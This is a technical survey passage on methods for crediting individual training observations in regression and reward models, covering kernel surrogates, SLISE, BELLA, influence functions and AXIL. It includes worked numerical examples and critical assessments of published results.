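Language-model developers use a regressor called a reward model to score how good people would find a response. Its training data are comparisons in which a person marked one of two responses as better. If the preferred response has score $r_1$ and the other has score $r_2$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The data contain no numerical outcomes to split a score into, so influence is the natural tool. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the comparisons determine differences between scores better than the scores themselves.

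*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) calculates influence on the reward model's score for a generated response. Later studies instead estimate influence on the model's loss over a chosen set of comparisons. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter reward model on 15,000 comparisons. To find cases where people had favoured an answer merely for its length, they looked for training comparisons that raised the model's loss on a separate set in which the better response was also short. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 comparisons with the most harmful influence in the original data to be mislabelled, against 13 of 100 random ones. The method is useful for deciding what to check, but 38 of the flagged labels were correct, so deleting everything it flags would also discard good data.

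*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses derivatives through training, as in MAGIC, to adjust the weights of about 155,000 comparisons. It changes the weights a little at a time and recalculates the derivatives after each change, so it never has to extrapolate to the effect of deleting a comparison outright. On held-out science, mathematics and coding comparisons, the resulting loss was 0.578, 15% lower than with equal weights. Keeping only the comparisons that TRAK rated highest gave a loss of 0.619. Part of the difference between the two methods may come from using graded weights instead of either keeping or dropping each comparison.

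## Can observations be credited from the model's predictions alone?

Exact weights and influence functions require the training outcomes or access to the model's internals. A homeowner who uses a valuation website has neither, but can collect a list of houses and the price the site predicts for each one. Ghidini and colleagues use such a list to score observations. They fit a surrogate with one coefficient per observation to the black box's predictions, then turn the coefficients into scores. SLISE and BELLA also work from inputs and predictions, but they explain one prediction at a time and use the observations to fit a local linear model.

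### A surrogate built one observation at a time

The surrogate is a weighted sum of kernels, one centred on each observation:

$$f^*(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,K(x_i, x).$$

Kernel ridge regression has the same form, but there the coefficients come from the measured outcomes $y_i$. Here they come from the black box's predictions $f(x_i)$, and most of them are zero. An algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit decides which observations get a coefficient. Multerer, Schneider and Sen (2023), in *Fast Empirical Scenarios*, give the version that Ghidini and colleagues use:

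1. Start with a surrogate that is zero everywhere, so the error at each observation is the whole prediction.
2. Pick the observation with the largest absolute error.
3. Refit the coefficients of all the picked observations, so that the surrogate equals the black box at each of them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the combined error (the root of the summed squares) falls below a chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of the combined predictions.

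Matching pursuit normally picks the building block most correlated with the current residual, as in *Tuning Free Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2017). In a kernel's function space, the inner product of a function with the kernel centred on $x_i$ is the function's value at $x_i$. If every observation has a similarity of 1 to itself, the usual rule therefore becomes "pick the largest error". The refitting in step 3 makes the pursuit "orthogonal". It also makes the error at every earlier pick zero, which guarantees a new pick every time, as *Simultaneously Sparse Solutions to Linear Inverse Problems with Multiple System Matrices* (2009) points out. Ghidini and colleagues word the rule as choosing the observation that minimises the largest remaining error, which would be a slower search and could pick different observations.

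We can run the algorithm by hand on the five observations from the least-squares example, whose inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The black box is the fitted line $1.68 + 0.28x$, which predicts 1.96, 2.24, 2.52, 2.80 and 4.48. The kernel is $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ with $\sigma = 2$, and the tolerance is 10%.

The largest prediction is at x = 10, so the algorithm picks that observation first, with a coefficient of 4.48. It is too far from the others to affect their errors noticeably. The algorithm picks x = 4 second, with a coefficient of 2.80. This observation is similar enough to its neighbours to explain part of their predictions, leaving errors of 0.34 at x = 3, 1.21 at x = 2 and 1.66 at x = 1. The largest error is now at x = 1, so the algorithm picks that observation third. Refitting gives coefficients of 1.68, 2.62 and 4.48 for x = 1, 4 and 10. The remaining errors, 0.04 at x = 2 and 0.14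 at x = 3, are about 2% of the predictions, and the algorithm stops.

The final score divides each coefficient's absolute value by the largest one:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{|c_i|}{\max_j |c_j|}.$$

In the example, the scores are 0.38, 0, 0, 0.59 and 1.

To save time, the algorithm builds a set of mutually orthogonal functions, called a Newton basis, instead of solving for the $c_i$ directly. The $j$-th function combines the kernels of the first $j$ picks, so each new pick adds one basis coefficient and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. These coefficients can't serve as scores because each basis function mixes several observations, so Ghidini and colleagues expand the basis functions at the end and collect the terms for each observation. Picking $m$ of $n$ observations takes time proportional to $m^2 n$, which is manageable for large tables if $m$ is small.

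### The error bound

Ghidini and colleagues state that the surrogate's error at every observation satisfies

$$|f(x_i) - f^*(x_i)| \le \varepsilon\,\|f\|_{\mathcal{H}},$$

where the tolerance passed to the algorithm is $\varepsilon^2$. Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the kernel's function space, and the norm $\|f\|_{\mathcal{H}}$ measures how large and how rough $f$ is by that kernel's standards. They add that the surrogate is also accurate between the observations if $f$ belongs to $\mathcal{H}$.

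The bound is of little use at the observations themselves, because the user can subtract $f^*(x_i)$ from $f(x_i)$ there, whereas the bound requires the norm of the black box, which nobody knows. The stopping rule in step 4 doesn't use the norm. A similar bound in Multerer and colleagues' paper depends on how much of the table of similarities the picked observations leave unexplained, which is different from the remaining prediction error.

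A guarantee between the observations requires the model's prediction function to lie in the kernel's space, but that function often lies outside it. Every function in the space of a continuous kernel is continuous, so the space excludes tree ensembles, whose predictions jump at each split. The Gaussian kernel's space contains no polynomials except the zero function, so it excludes both the straight line in the five-point example and the quadratic function that Ghidini and colleagues use as their first test.

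In the example, the surrogate is accurate to within 0.14 at all five observations, but at x = 7, in the gap between 4 and 10, it predicts 0.75 where the black box predicts 3.64. A wider kernel would predict better in the gap, but small errors at the observations still don't show how accurate the surrogate is there. A user who can query the black box should therefore check a few points in the gap.

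### Two formulas and 101 possums

Ghidini and colleagues test the method on two known functions and one trained model.

| Target | Kernel | Tolerance | Observations kept | Order of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic function | Gaussian, length scale √7 | $10^{-3}$ | 36 of 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ |
| Ackley function | Matérn 3/2 | $10^{-3}$ | 370 of 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ |
| AdaBoost on possum data | Exponential, length scale $9.32 \times 10^{-4}$ | $10^{-2}$ | 20 of 101 | $10^{-3}$ |

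The first function is $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 1$, evaluated at 1,000 points drawn from a standard normal distribution. The method keeps 3.6% of these points, whereas a quadratic kernel would have needed at most six points, because a quadratic function of two variables has six coefficients. The number of "important" observations therefore depends on both the function and how well the kernel suits it. Ghidini and colleagues call the choice of kernel "of paramount importance" and leave its effect on the scores to future work.

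The Ackley function is a standard test for optimisation algorithms because it has many local optima. Ghidini and colleagues report that the selected points mostly correspond to these optima, and that the highest scores lie where points are sparse. The function has a dip near each point with whole-number coordinates. Nearly all the simulated points lie within three units of the centre, where there are about 29 dips and a similar number of peaks between them. But there are 370 selected points, about six for every optimum, so they must also cover much of the area around and between the optima.

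The two simulations give opposite results at the edge of the data. For the quadratic function, the surrogate is most accurate at the boundary, and Ghidini and colleagues call boundary points "perfect candidates for interpolation". For the Ackley function, it is least accurate there, which they attribute to the boundary being statistically the hardest area to reproduce. Each explanation is plausible alone, but neither predicts both results. Both the function and the kernel changed between the two tests, so the results cannot show which change reversed the pattern.

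Only the possum test uses an actual black box. The regressor is AdaBoost, which combines many weak models, and it predicts an animal's length from measurements such as skull width and foot length. The two possums with the highest scores, numbers 24 and 48, are nearly opposites. One has a narrow head, long feet and large ears, and the other has a wide head, short feet and small ears. Ghidini and colleagues call the selected animals the most representative, but they are more like extremes from which the range of the data can be reconstructed than typical possums.

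The length scale in this test is puzzling. Ghidini and colleagues chose it by cross-validation and cite Baroli, Harbrecht and Multerer (2023), in *Samplet basis pursuit*, for the kernel, which is

$$K(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{r}{\ell\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $r$ is the distance between the inputs, $d$ the number of features and $\ell$ the length scale. The measurements are standardised. With $\ell = 9.32 \times 10^{-4}$ and six to ten features, two possums that differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in a single measurement would have a similarity below $10^{-14}$. No possum would then carry any information about another. The surrogate would be right for the 20 selected animals and predict a length of zero for the other 81 (or the average length, if the predictions were centred first). That is incompatible with a reconstruction error of $10^{-3}$.

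Perhaps the reported number multiplies the distance instead of dividing it. The kernel would then be almost flat, with a similarity above 0.99 even for two possums ten standard deviations apart. This reading fits the small error better, but it would make the individual coefficients very hard to interpret.

### What the score measures

The scores depend only on inputs and predictions, so two models that make the same predictions at the listed inputs get the same scores, even if their training data were entirely different. The listed inputs need not be training observations. A homeowner could score 500 houses that the website's builders have never seen, and the formula would still return numbers between 0 and 1. The score measures how useful an observation is for reconstructing the prediction function with a particular kernel, which is different from the observation's influence on training.

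In the five-point example, if the fifth observation had an outcome of 10, it would have no removal effect. Its score would still be 1, because it has the largest prediction and no neighbour that could replace it.

The three tests also do not compare the scores with removal effects. They show that a few observations can reproduce the predictions, which is evidence for the surrogate, but not whether the highest-scoring observations affected the black box. That question does not apply to the two simulated functions, because they were not trained.

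The scores also depend on which value is treated as zero. Subtracting the average, 2.80, from the five predictions gives −0.84, −0.56, −0.28, 0 and 1.68. With the same kernel and tolerance, the algorithm now stops after picking x = 10 and x = 1. The observation at x = 4, which had the second-highest score, 0.59, now has none, although the predictions have only shifted by a constant. Analysts should therefore say whether the predictions were centred, just as with contributions measured from a reference value.

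The rule in step 2 determines how much the selection reflects the black box and how much it reflects only the layout of the data. An alternative rule, which ignores the predictions and picks whichever observation the earlier picks cover least well, would give every model on the same data the same list. *Convergence rate of the data-independent P-greedy algorithm in kernel-based approximation* (Santin and Haasdonk, 2016) proves that for a common class of kernels this rule's picks end up evenly spread. Rules that use the errors adapt to the function, and *Analysis of target data-dependent greedy kernel algorithms* (Wenzel, Santin and Haasdonk, 2021) proves that they reach a given accuracy with fewer points. According to *On the optimality of target-data-dependent kernel greedy interpolation* (2023), the gain is an extra factor of up to $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the error bound after $n$ picks, or a tenth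 after 100. A list chosen using the errors therefore depends on the function as well as on the positions of the observations.

### From one score to a score per prediction

These global scores have a counterpart for individual predictions, which works like the split by $\alpha_i$ in kernel ridge regression. At a query $x$, observation $i$ adds

$$c_i\,K(x_i, x)$$

to the surrogate's prediction. These terms have signs and are in the units of the prediction, and they add up to $f^*(x)$ exactly.

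In the example, the terms at the query x = 5 are 0.03 for the observation at x = 1, 2.04 for the one at x = 4 and 0.01 for the one at x = 10. The observation at x = 10 has a global score of 1 but accounts for less than half a percent of this prediction, because its kernel is almost zero at a distance of five. The global ranking could be quite misleading as an explanation of one price.

The terms add up to 2.08, while the black box predicts 3.08. So the split is exact for the surrogate but about a third too low for the model it is supposed to explain. Any report of such a split should include the remainder, $f(x) - f^*(x)$. If the remainder is as large as the terms, the split is not worth interpreting.

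### Near-duplicates

The coefficients behave worst when two picked observations are very similar. Suppose two houses have a similarity of 0.99 and the black box predicts 1.0 for the first and 1.1 for the second, in units of 100,000 dollars. A surrogate that matches both predictions has to satisfy

$$c_1 + 0.99\,c_2 = 1.0, \qquad 0.99\,c_1 + c_2 = 1.1.$$

The solution is $c_1 \approx -4.47$ and $c_2 \approx 5.53$. The surrogate represents two prices of about 100,000 dollars with one term of minus 447,000 and another of plus 553,000. The two kernels are nearly identical, so the coefficients must be large and opposite in sign to produce a difference of 0.1 between the predictions. If both predictions were 1.0, both coefficients would be 0.50.

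Either house alone would approximate both prices well. But taking absolute values hides the cancellation, and the resulting scores of 0.81 and 1 make both houses look important.

The scores depend on the tolerance as well as on the houses. The algorithm picks the second house first, with a coefficient of 1.1, which leaves an error of −0.089 at the first house, or about 6% of the predictions. With a tolerance of 10%, the algorithm stops there and the first house scores 0. With a tolerance of 5%, it continues and the first house scores 0.81. A ridge penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ would give coefficients of 0.05 and 0.96, and the first house would score 0.05. There is no obvious reason to prefer any of these three scores.

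The Newton basis gives much more stable coefficients, 1.1 and −0.63. Converting them back causes the problem, because it divides the second by 0.14, the size of the small part of the first house's kernel that the second house's kernel cannot reproduce. Some of the same researchers recognise this problem in related work. Multerer and colleagues warn that plain kernels form a poorly conditioned basis, meaning that small changes in the data can cause large changes in the coefficients, and Baroli and colleagues write that the equations usually need regularisation. When Multerer and colleagues summarise a dataset by a few weighted scenarios, they add a step that makes all the weights non-negative and sum to one. This prevents cancellation, but it would also prevent the surrogate from matching most functions.

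If the possum kernel was as flat as the second reading of its length scale implies, every pair of animals was about as similar as these two houses. Possums 24 and 48 could then rank at the top largely because of cancelling coefficients. Printing the signed $c_i$ alongside the scores would have shown whether they did.

### SLISE

A kernel surrogate is meant to reproduce the black box everywhere, which is harder than approximating it around one query with a linear model, as LIME does. But LIME and SHAP evaluate the black box at artificial inputs, which can be unrealistic. For example, a random combination of features might describe a house with one room and four bathrooms, and the black box's prediction for it would be close to arbitrary.

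*Explaining any black box model using real data* (Björklund, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with SLISE (sparse linear subset explanations), which uses only existing observations. One application is to jets, the sprays of particles from a collision. Altering a jet at random could break the conservation of energy, so an explanation based on altered jets would partly describe how the model handles impossible events.

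SLISE looks for the linear model that passes exactly through the query's prediction and comes within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the black box at as many other observations as possible. Let $r_i$ be the difference between the black box and the linear model at observation $i$. SLISE minimises

$$\sum_{i:\,|r_i| \le \varepsilon} \left(\frac{r_i^2}{n} - \varepsilon^2\right)$$

plus a penalty on large coefficients. Each observation within the tolerance lowers the sum by almost $\varepsilon^2$, and those outside it don't count, however far off they are. All the $r_i^2/n$ terms together cannot exceed $\varepsilon^2$. Apart from the penalty, then, covering one more observation is always at least as good as any improvement in fit on those already covered.

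SLISE subtracts the query's inputs and prediction from every row and fits without an intercept, which forces the model through the query. Finding the largest subset is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. SLISE first solves a smoothed version of the problem that has a single optimum, then sharpens the cut-off at $\varepsilon$ in stages, starting each stage from the previous solution. This usually gives a good answer but may miss the best one.

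The subset need not be close to the query. Suppose nine observations lie at x = 0, 1, …, 8 and the black box predicts 9 for those at 3, 4 and 5, and $x$ for the rest. For the query x = 1, SLISE finds the line y = x and a subset of six observations, which includes the one at x = 8 but not the closer one at x = 3. The subset shows where the explanation holds, which Björklund and colleagues rightly present as an advantage over methods that give no such range. It is not a list of similar cases or of the observations that produced the prediction.

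The only regression example uses a table of cars. A random forest of 500 trees predicts that one car does 20.8 miles per gallon. According to SLISE, the car's low weight and small engine displacement raise the prediction, and its tuning for fast acceleration lowers it. The quarter-mile time matters more for this prediction than it does in the forest's overall ranking of features.

Björklund and colleagues compared SLISE with LIME and SHAP on the cars and on several classification tasks. SLISE and SHAP always matched the black box at the query, while LIME was sometimes further off than a single linear model for the whole dataset. SLISE also had the best coverage, which is the share of observations where the explanation comes within 0.1 of the black box. It generally gave the best prediction for the query's nearest neighbour too.

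Some of these results follow from how the methods work. SLISE matches the query because the fit forces it to, and covers many observations because it maximises their number. Likewise, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that a common version of SHAP had a reconstruction error of at most $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$ in 3,240 explanations, but adds that this holds by construction and is not evidence of stability. The nearest-neighbour test is more informative, since SLISE doesn't optimise for it. When Björklund and colleagues repeated the explanations, SLISE gave less consistent results for the cars and for one image dataset, where observations were few relative to the number of features. The cars are the only regression data, so the evidence that SLISE works well for regressors is still limited.

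The tolerance also determines how local an explanation is. Björklund and colleagues chose it so that a linear model would cover about half of the dataset, which is a large neighbourhood for a local explanation.

### BELLA

*BELLA* (Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek, 2023) defines the neighbourhood by distance instead. The method, whose name stands for black-box model explanations by local linear approximations, is specifically for regressors. It sorts the observations by their distance from the query and fits linear models to larger and larger sets of the nearest ones, starting with twice as many observations as there are features.

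Each fit has three stages. BELLA drops features that the others nearly determine, uses the lasso (a penalty that sets some coefficients to exactly zero) to select among the rest, and then fits ordinary least squares to the selected features. It rates the result by

$$\mathfrak{R} = 1 - \frac{\delta}{\mu},$$

where $\delta$ is the mean squared error of the linear model and $\mu$ is what that error would be, on average, if its predictions were paired with the observations at random. A perfect fit scores 1. BELLA keeps the neighbourhood with the highest lower confidence limit for $\mathfrak{R}$, which rewards size because the margin of error shrinks as the number of observations grows. A wide neighbourhood usually also has more varied predictions, which raises $\mu$ and favours size further.

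BELLA outputs an equation and the number of observations it applies to. For one customer of an Iranian telecom company, a black box predicted a commercial value of 551 dollars. BELLA's equation uses four features, including age and time spent on calls. It gives about 557 dollars for this customer and applies to 476 others. A user can apply the equation to any of those other customers and compare the result with the black box's prediction.

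In the nine-point example, BELLA could not skip the observations at 3, 4 and 5 to reach those at 6, 7 and 8. It would have to stop before the irregular stretch or fit a worse line through everything. Its neighbourhoods are therefore easier to describe than those of SLISE, and an irregularity close to the query produces a poor fit instead of being hidden among the outliers.

Radulovic and colleagues tested the method on 12 regression datasets with a neural network as the black box. The comparison includes MAPLE, an earlier method that weights real training observations with a random forest and then fits a linear model. These are the averages over all the datasets.

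| Method | Error against the black box (rescaled) | Share of training data covered | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.10 | 3.8% | 0.75 |
| SHAP | 0 | 0% | 0.69 |
| MAPLE | 0.02 | 24.6% | 0.66 |
| BELLA | 0.05 | 49.5% | 0.85 |

Robustness is the average agreement between the coefficients for a query and those for its five nearest neighbours, where identical explanations score 1. BELLA also used fewer features than SHAP and MAPLE. On a superconductor dataset, it used about 14, compared with 70 for SHAP and 81 for MAPLE. LIME requires the number of features as a setting, which was set to BELLA's number. The results were much the same with a random forest as the black box.

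BELLA clearly improves on LIME here, with half the error for the same number of features. Its lead in coverage means less, because the table defines coverage differently for each method. Coverage is the size of the neighbourhood for BELLA, the number of observations with a positive weight for MAPLE, and the number of observations within the explanation's feature ranges for LIME. Unlike the coverage test for SLISE, none of these counts measures whether the explanation is accurate at the observations it covers.

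The robustness result also comes partly from the large neighbourhoods. When each covers half of the data, two neighbouring queries share most of their observations and so get similar equations. On a dataset of wind measurements, BELLA's neighbourhood was the entire training set for every query, so it explained every prediction with the same global linear regression, and its robustness was 0.99. MAPLE, with smaller neighbourhoods, had less than half of BELLA's average error. Someone who mainly wants to know what the black box does near one query may well prefer MAPLE.

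Radulovic and colleagues also tested BELLA on an ordinary linear regression, whose important features are known. On average, BELLA recovered 85% of the five most important features. This is a decent result, but a linear explanation could in principle have matched the model exactly.

BELLA never queries the black box. It needs only a table of inputs and numeric outputs, which could be measured house prices just as well as predictions. This is convenient if the model is no longer available, but it limits the explanation to what the table contains. *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* (2023) addresses the same situation by recomputing the explanation on many bootstrap samples of the table. The spread of the resulting coefficients shows how far to trust them. BELLA reports no such spread, and always returning the same equation for the same table does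 not make that equation certain.

Neither SLISE nor BELLA scores the observations, but weights are easy to derive for BELLA. Its final step is a least-squares fit to the black box's predictions in the neighbourhood. The usual least-squares weights, calculated from the selected features of the neighbourhood's inputs, therefore split the value for the query among those predictions. For the telecom customer, they would divide the 557 dollars among the predicted values of 477 customers, including that customer. The table doesn't show how the black box arrived at those 477 predictions or which past customers it learned them from.

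## Why do attribution methods disagree, and how can they be tested?

Two attribution methods can rank the same observations differently because one of them is inaccurate or because they measure different things. The five-point regression (inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4) has an example of each. At the query x = 5, influence functions rank the observation at x = 4 first, but deleting the one at x = 10 changes the prediction far more. Influence functions are supposed to estimate the effect of deletion, so their ranking is wrong here. Weights and removal effects, however, measure different things, and the observation at x = 1 has the smallest weight but the third-largest removal effect. Both values are exact, so a better algorithm would not reduce the disagreement.

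In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use "approximation error" for inaccuracies like the influence function's and "specification mismatch" for differences like the one between weights and removal effects. They argue that researchers often blame approximation error for disagreements that come from mismatch.

### Behaviour, change and training process

In this framework, three choices define a score. The first is the behaviour to explain, such as the predicted price or the loss. The second is the change to the observation, such as deleting it or giving it more weight. The third is the training process by which the model responds, such as a full refit or a single gradient step. The score of observation $k$ for query $q$ is then

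$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[B(q;\theta_k) - B(q;\theta)\right],$$

where $B$ is the behaviour, $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the actual model and $\theta_k$ for the parameters after the change. The expectation averages over any randomness in training.

The main scores for regressors fit in as follows.

| Score | Behaviour | Change to the observation | Response of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
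| Observation weight | Predicted value | Raise its outcome by one unit | Recalculate with the structure fixed |
| Removal effect | Predicted value | Delete it | Refit completely |
| Influence function | Predicted value or loss | Change its weight slightly | Move to the new minimum nearby |
| Surrogate coefficient times similarity | Surrogate's prediction | Delete its kernel term | None |

The row for a contribution is the same as the row for a weight, except that the outcome drops to zero instead of rising by one unit. This is why contributions depend on the reference value and weights don't.

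The last row is a bit forced, because neither the training data nor the black box changes. Li and colleagues do something similar for scores that only measure how similar two inputs are, by constructing an artificial one-step update for which the similarity is exactly the influence. So a score can fit the framework and still describe a change that nobody cares about.

### Exact scores with different rankings

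Li and colleagues tested how much each choice matters, using a logistic regression that recognises clothing in small images. A ridge penalty gives its loss a single minimum, so they could calculate the effects of most changes directly. They trained it on 20,000 images and, for each of 1,000 queries, ranked 1,000 training images under different specifications.

They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0. In the five-point example, the rankings by weight and by size of removal effect agree on eight of the ten pairs, so τ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

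| Choice | Comparison | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.00 |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.75 |
| Behaviour | Loss and raw class score | 0.41 |
| Change | Deletion and a tiny extra weight | 0.98 |
| Change | Deletion and a larger extra weight | 0.77 |
| Process | One gradient step and five | 0.96 |
| Process | One gradient step and re-optimisation | 0.04 |

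The margins measure how far the correct class is ahead of the others. The hard margin uses only the highest-scoring other class, while the soft margin accounts for all of them.

The last row is the most striking because many popular methods use gradient steps and many others use the inverse Hessian. The comparison is not exact, because the re-optimisation response includes damping. But damping makes the inverse Hessian behave more like a plain gradient step, so the agreement would probably be no better without it.

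A small convolutional network gave similar results for behaviour and process, with a τ of 0.50 between loss and raw class score and 0.06 between one step and re-optimisation. Between deletion and extra weight, however, τ was close to zero even at a small extra weight, and the two effects had the same sign in only about 5% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. The most likely explanation is that re-optimising the network shifted all the results in a common direction and hid the effects of individual images, so this part of the check is hard to interpret.

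All of these are classification tasks, and the values of τ would differ for a regressor, but the argument still applies, as the five-point regression shows. The observation at x = 10 lies slightly below the fitted line. One gradient step on that observation, with a step size of 0.001, lowers both the intercept and the slope, and the prediction for the query x = 2 falls by 0.010. If we instead give the observation 10% more weight and refit the line, the line pivots and the prediction at x = 2 rises by about 0.002. The two effects have opposite signs even though both calculations are exact.

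### Explaining the loss or the predicted number

Deleting an observation may change the prediction a lot but the loss only a little. Suppose the true outcome at x = 5 turns out to be 4, so the prediction of 3.08 is 0.92 too low. Deleting the observation at x = 10 raises the prediction to 5.00, which is 1.00 too high, so the loss (half the squared error) rises only from 0.42 to 0.50. Deleting the observation at x = 4 lowers the prediction to 2.78 and raises the loss to 0.74. The observation at x = 10 has by far the largest effect on the prediction but only the fourth-largest on the loss.

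Li and colleagues prove that two behaviours give identical exact rankings if one is a strictly increasing function of the other, which is why the loss and the soft margin agree perfectly. Squared error is not a strictly increasing function of the prediction, because it falls as the prediction approaches the true value and rises once the prediction passes it.

In regression, the influences of a very small change on the loss and on the prediction differ only by a factor, the prediction error, so for a single query they rank observations in the same order of size. The two rankings can differ for a classifier with several classes, because its loss depends on the scores of all the classes. Even in regression, influence on the loss can't rank observations if the prediction is exactly right, because every first-order influence on the loss is then zero. The rankings can also differ when an analyst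 adds up influences over many queries, because the worst-predicted houses dominate the total influence on the loss.

The loss isn't always the best behaviour to use for finding harmful data, though it is a natural choice. Li and colleagues gave 20% of the training images in a ten-class task wrong labels and looked for them with several methods. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.20 for random guessing. Replacing the loss with the raw class score raised this area from 0.35 to 0.60 for TracIn, which compares the gradients of an observation and a query at several points during training. The same change lowered it from 0.54 to 0.42 for LiSSA, which approximates the inverse Hessian. An analyst therefore has to choose the behaviour and the method together.

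### Changing an outcome in boosted trees

Geertsema and Lu ran two tests on regressors, comparing AXIL, their exact weights for boosting, with three other methods for boosted trees.

- BoostIn is an adaptation of TracIn. With squared error, TracIn's score for boosting is a sum of products. For every tree in which the query and the training observation share a leaf, it multiplies their residuals at that stage.
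- TREX fits a kernel surrogate with a ridge penalty to the boosted model's predictions and splits the surrogate's prediction into one term per training observation.
- LeafInfluence adapts influence functions to the values in the trees' leaves.

They used 20 standard datasets with between 252 and 10,000 observations and fitted 100 trees to each. For the first test, they picked 30 training observations per dataset and raised each one's outcome by one standard deviation, keeping the trees' splits fixed. They then correlated the change each method implied with the true change in up to 50 test predictions.

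BoostIn's average correlation was about 0.28 and TREX's about 0.67, but the results varied a lot between datasets. On data about computer processors, TREX reached 0.98 and BoostIn only 0.02, while on data about forest fires both reached 0.13. The paper's abstract lists LeafInfluence among the methods that generally fail this test, but the results table has no figures for it.

Geertsema and Lu used AXIL's weights, which are exact when the splits are fixed, to calculate the true changes. AXIL's correlation was therefore 1.000 everywhere, and they acknowledge that this result holds by construction. The test is useful for checking whether another method's scores can be used in place of weights, but it can't show that AXIL is the better explanation.

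BoostIn's correlation is low mostly because of specification mismatch. In the small tree for house prices, the sales at 200 and 320 thousand dollars both have a weight of 1/4. Their residuals differ, so BoostIn would give them different scores. Its scores also contain the query's residual, which is positive for some queries and negative for others. The test pools all the queries into one correlation, which penalises BoostIn for these changes of sign even where it ranks the observations for each query sensibly.

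### Removing observations and retraining

The second test is harder for AXIL because retraining can change the trees. For each of up to 100 test predictions per dataset, Geertsema and Lu ranked the training observations by the absolute size of their scores. They removed the top 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2% in turn, retrained the model each time and averaged the absolute changes in that prediction. With 1,000 training observations, this removes 1 to 20 of them. A larger average change means that a method is better at finding observations that the prediction depends on.

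| Method | Best or tied for best | Sole best |
|---|---|---|
| AXIL | 18 of 20 | 5 |
| BoostIn | 11 of 20 | 2 |
| TREX | 9 of 20 | 0 |
| LeafInfluence | 1 of 14 | 0 |

LeafInfluence was too slow for the six largest datasets. "Tied" means that a paired test found no significant difference from the best method. AXIL had the highest average on 14 datasets, but its lead was often small. On the concrete-strength data, removing the observations it selected changed the predictions by 3.84 on average, compared with 3.39 for TREX, 3.27 for BoostIn and 0.85 for random removals. Its largest relative lead was on the Titanic data, where it averaged 13.99 and TREX averaged 9.75.

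These results are much better evidence for AXIL than the first test, because nothing guarantees them. They also show that a score can be useful for predicting something it doesn't strictly measure. An AXIL weight doesn't include the residual, which matters a great deal when we delete a single observation. But the test mostly removes groups, and an observation with a large weight usually shares many leaves with the query. Removing a group of such observations forces the retrained model to rely on less similar ones. That would explain why the weights do well, but the paper doesn't compare AXIL with a simple list of nearest neighbours or of observations that often share the query's leaf. The only simple baseline is random removal, which any reasonable method should beat.

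The choice of which behaviour to measure may also have helped AXIL. Geertsema and Lu adapted an earlier test that ranked observations by their effect on the loss and measured how much the loss rose after retraining. They replaced the loss with the predicted value because AXIL explains the prediction. This suits someone who wants to understand a valuation, but BoostIn's scores concern the loss and give more weight to trees at which the query's residual was large. The two behaviours can therefore produce different rankings even for a single query. A fair comparison would report both versions of the test.

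### A controlled test on language models

Removal tests show whether high-scoring observations matter, but not whether they matter for the reason an analyst would assume. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for influence functions in a controlled evaluation using language models. These models predict words rather than quantities, but the design would work for regressors too.

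They picked properties that a model should learn from identifiable sentences, such as a grammatical rule or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. For each property, they trained one model on the full text and another on the text without the sentences that contain it. They kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the other got wrong, which showed that the removed sentences were necessary. They then scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct version of the test case minus its influence on an incorrect version, and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set.

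The models were small by current standards, trained on up to 5.6 billion words and word fragments. Removing the relevant sentences often had a clear effect. For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For facts, it fell by only three or four percentage points.

Influence functions found the removed sentences more reliably for some properties than for others. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten came from the removed set. The figure was at most 51% for two other grammatical rules and at most 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, it was at most 35% with one body of text and 26% with Wikipedia. A simple keyword search found the sentences with reflexive pronouns 100% of the time, but did worse than influence functions on most other properties.

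Many of the remaining sentences were related more loosely to the property. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to their rescaling of all gradients to the same length, which makes a single name count for more in a very short text.

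So the scores partly tracked the property and partly tracked shared words and sentence length. However, the percentages are not error rates, because a sentence outside the removed set may also have helped the model, and the experiment did not remove such sentences one by one to check. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained each model with only one random seed.

In a similar test for house prices, an analyst could remove all sales of houses with swimming pools from the training data, confirm that the valuations of such houses change, and check whether the scores rank those sales highly. If the highest-scoring sales were instead houses of the same size without pools, the analyst would know not to treat the ranking as evidence about pools.

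### Randomness in retraining

All removal tests compare two trained models. Neural networks trained on the same data can differ because their starting parameters and the order of the data are random, so some of the measured removal effect is due to chance. Least squares and kernel ridge regression don't have this problem, and boosted trees largely avoid it when every tree uses all the data, as in the tests of AXIL.

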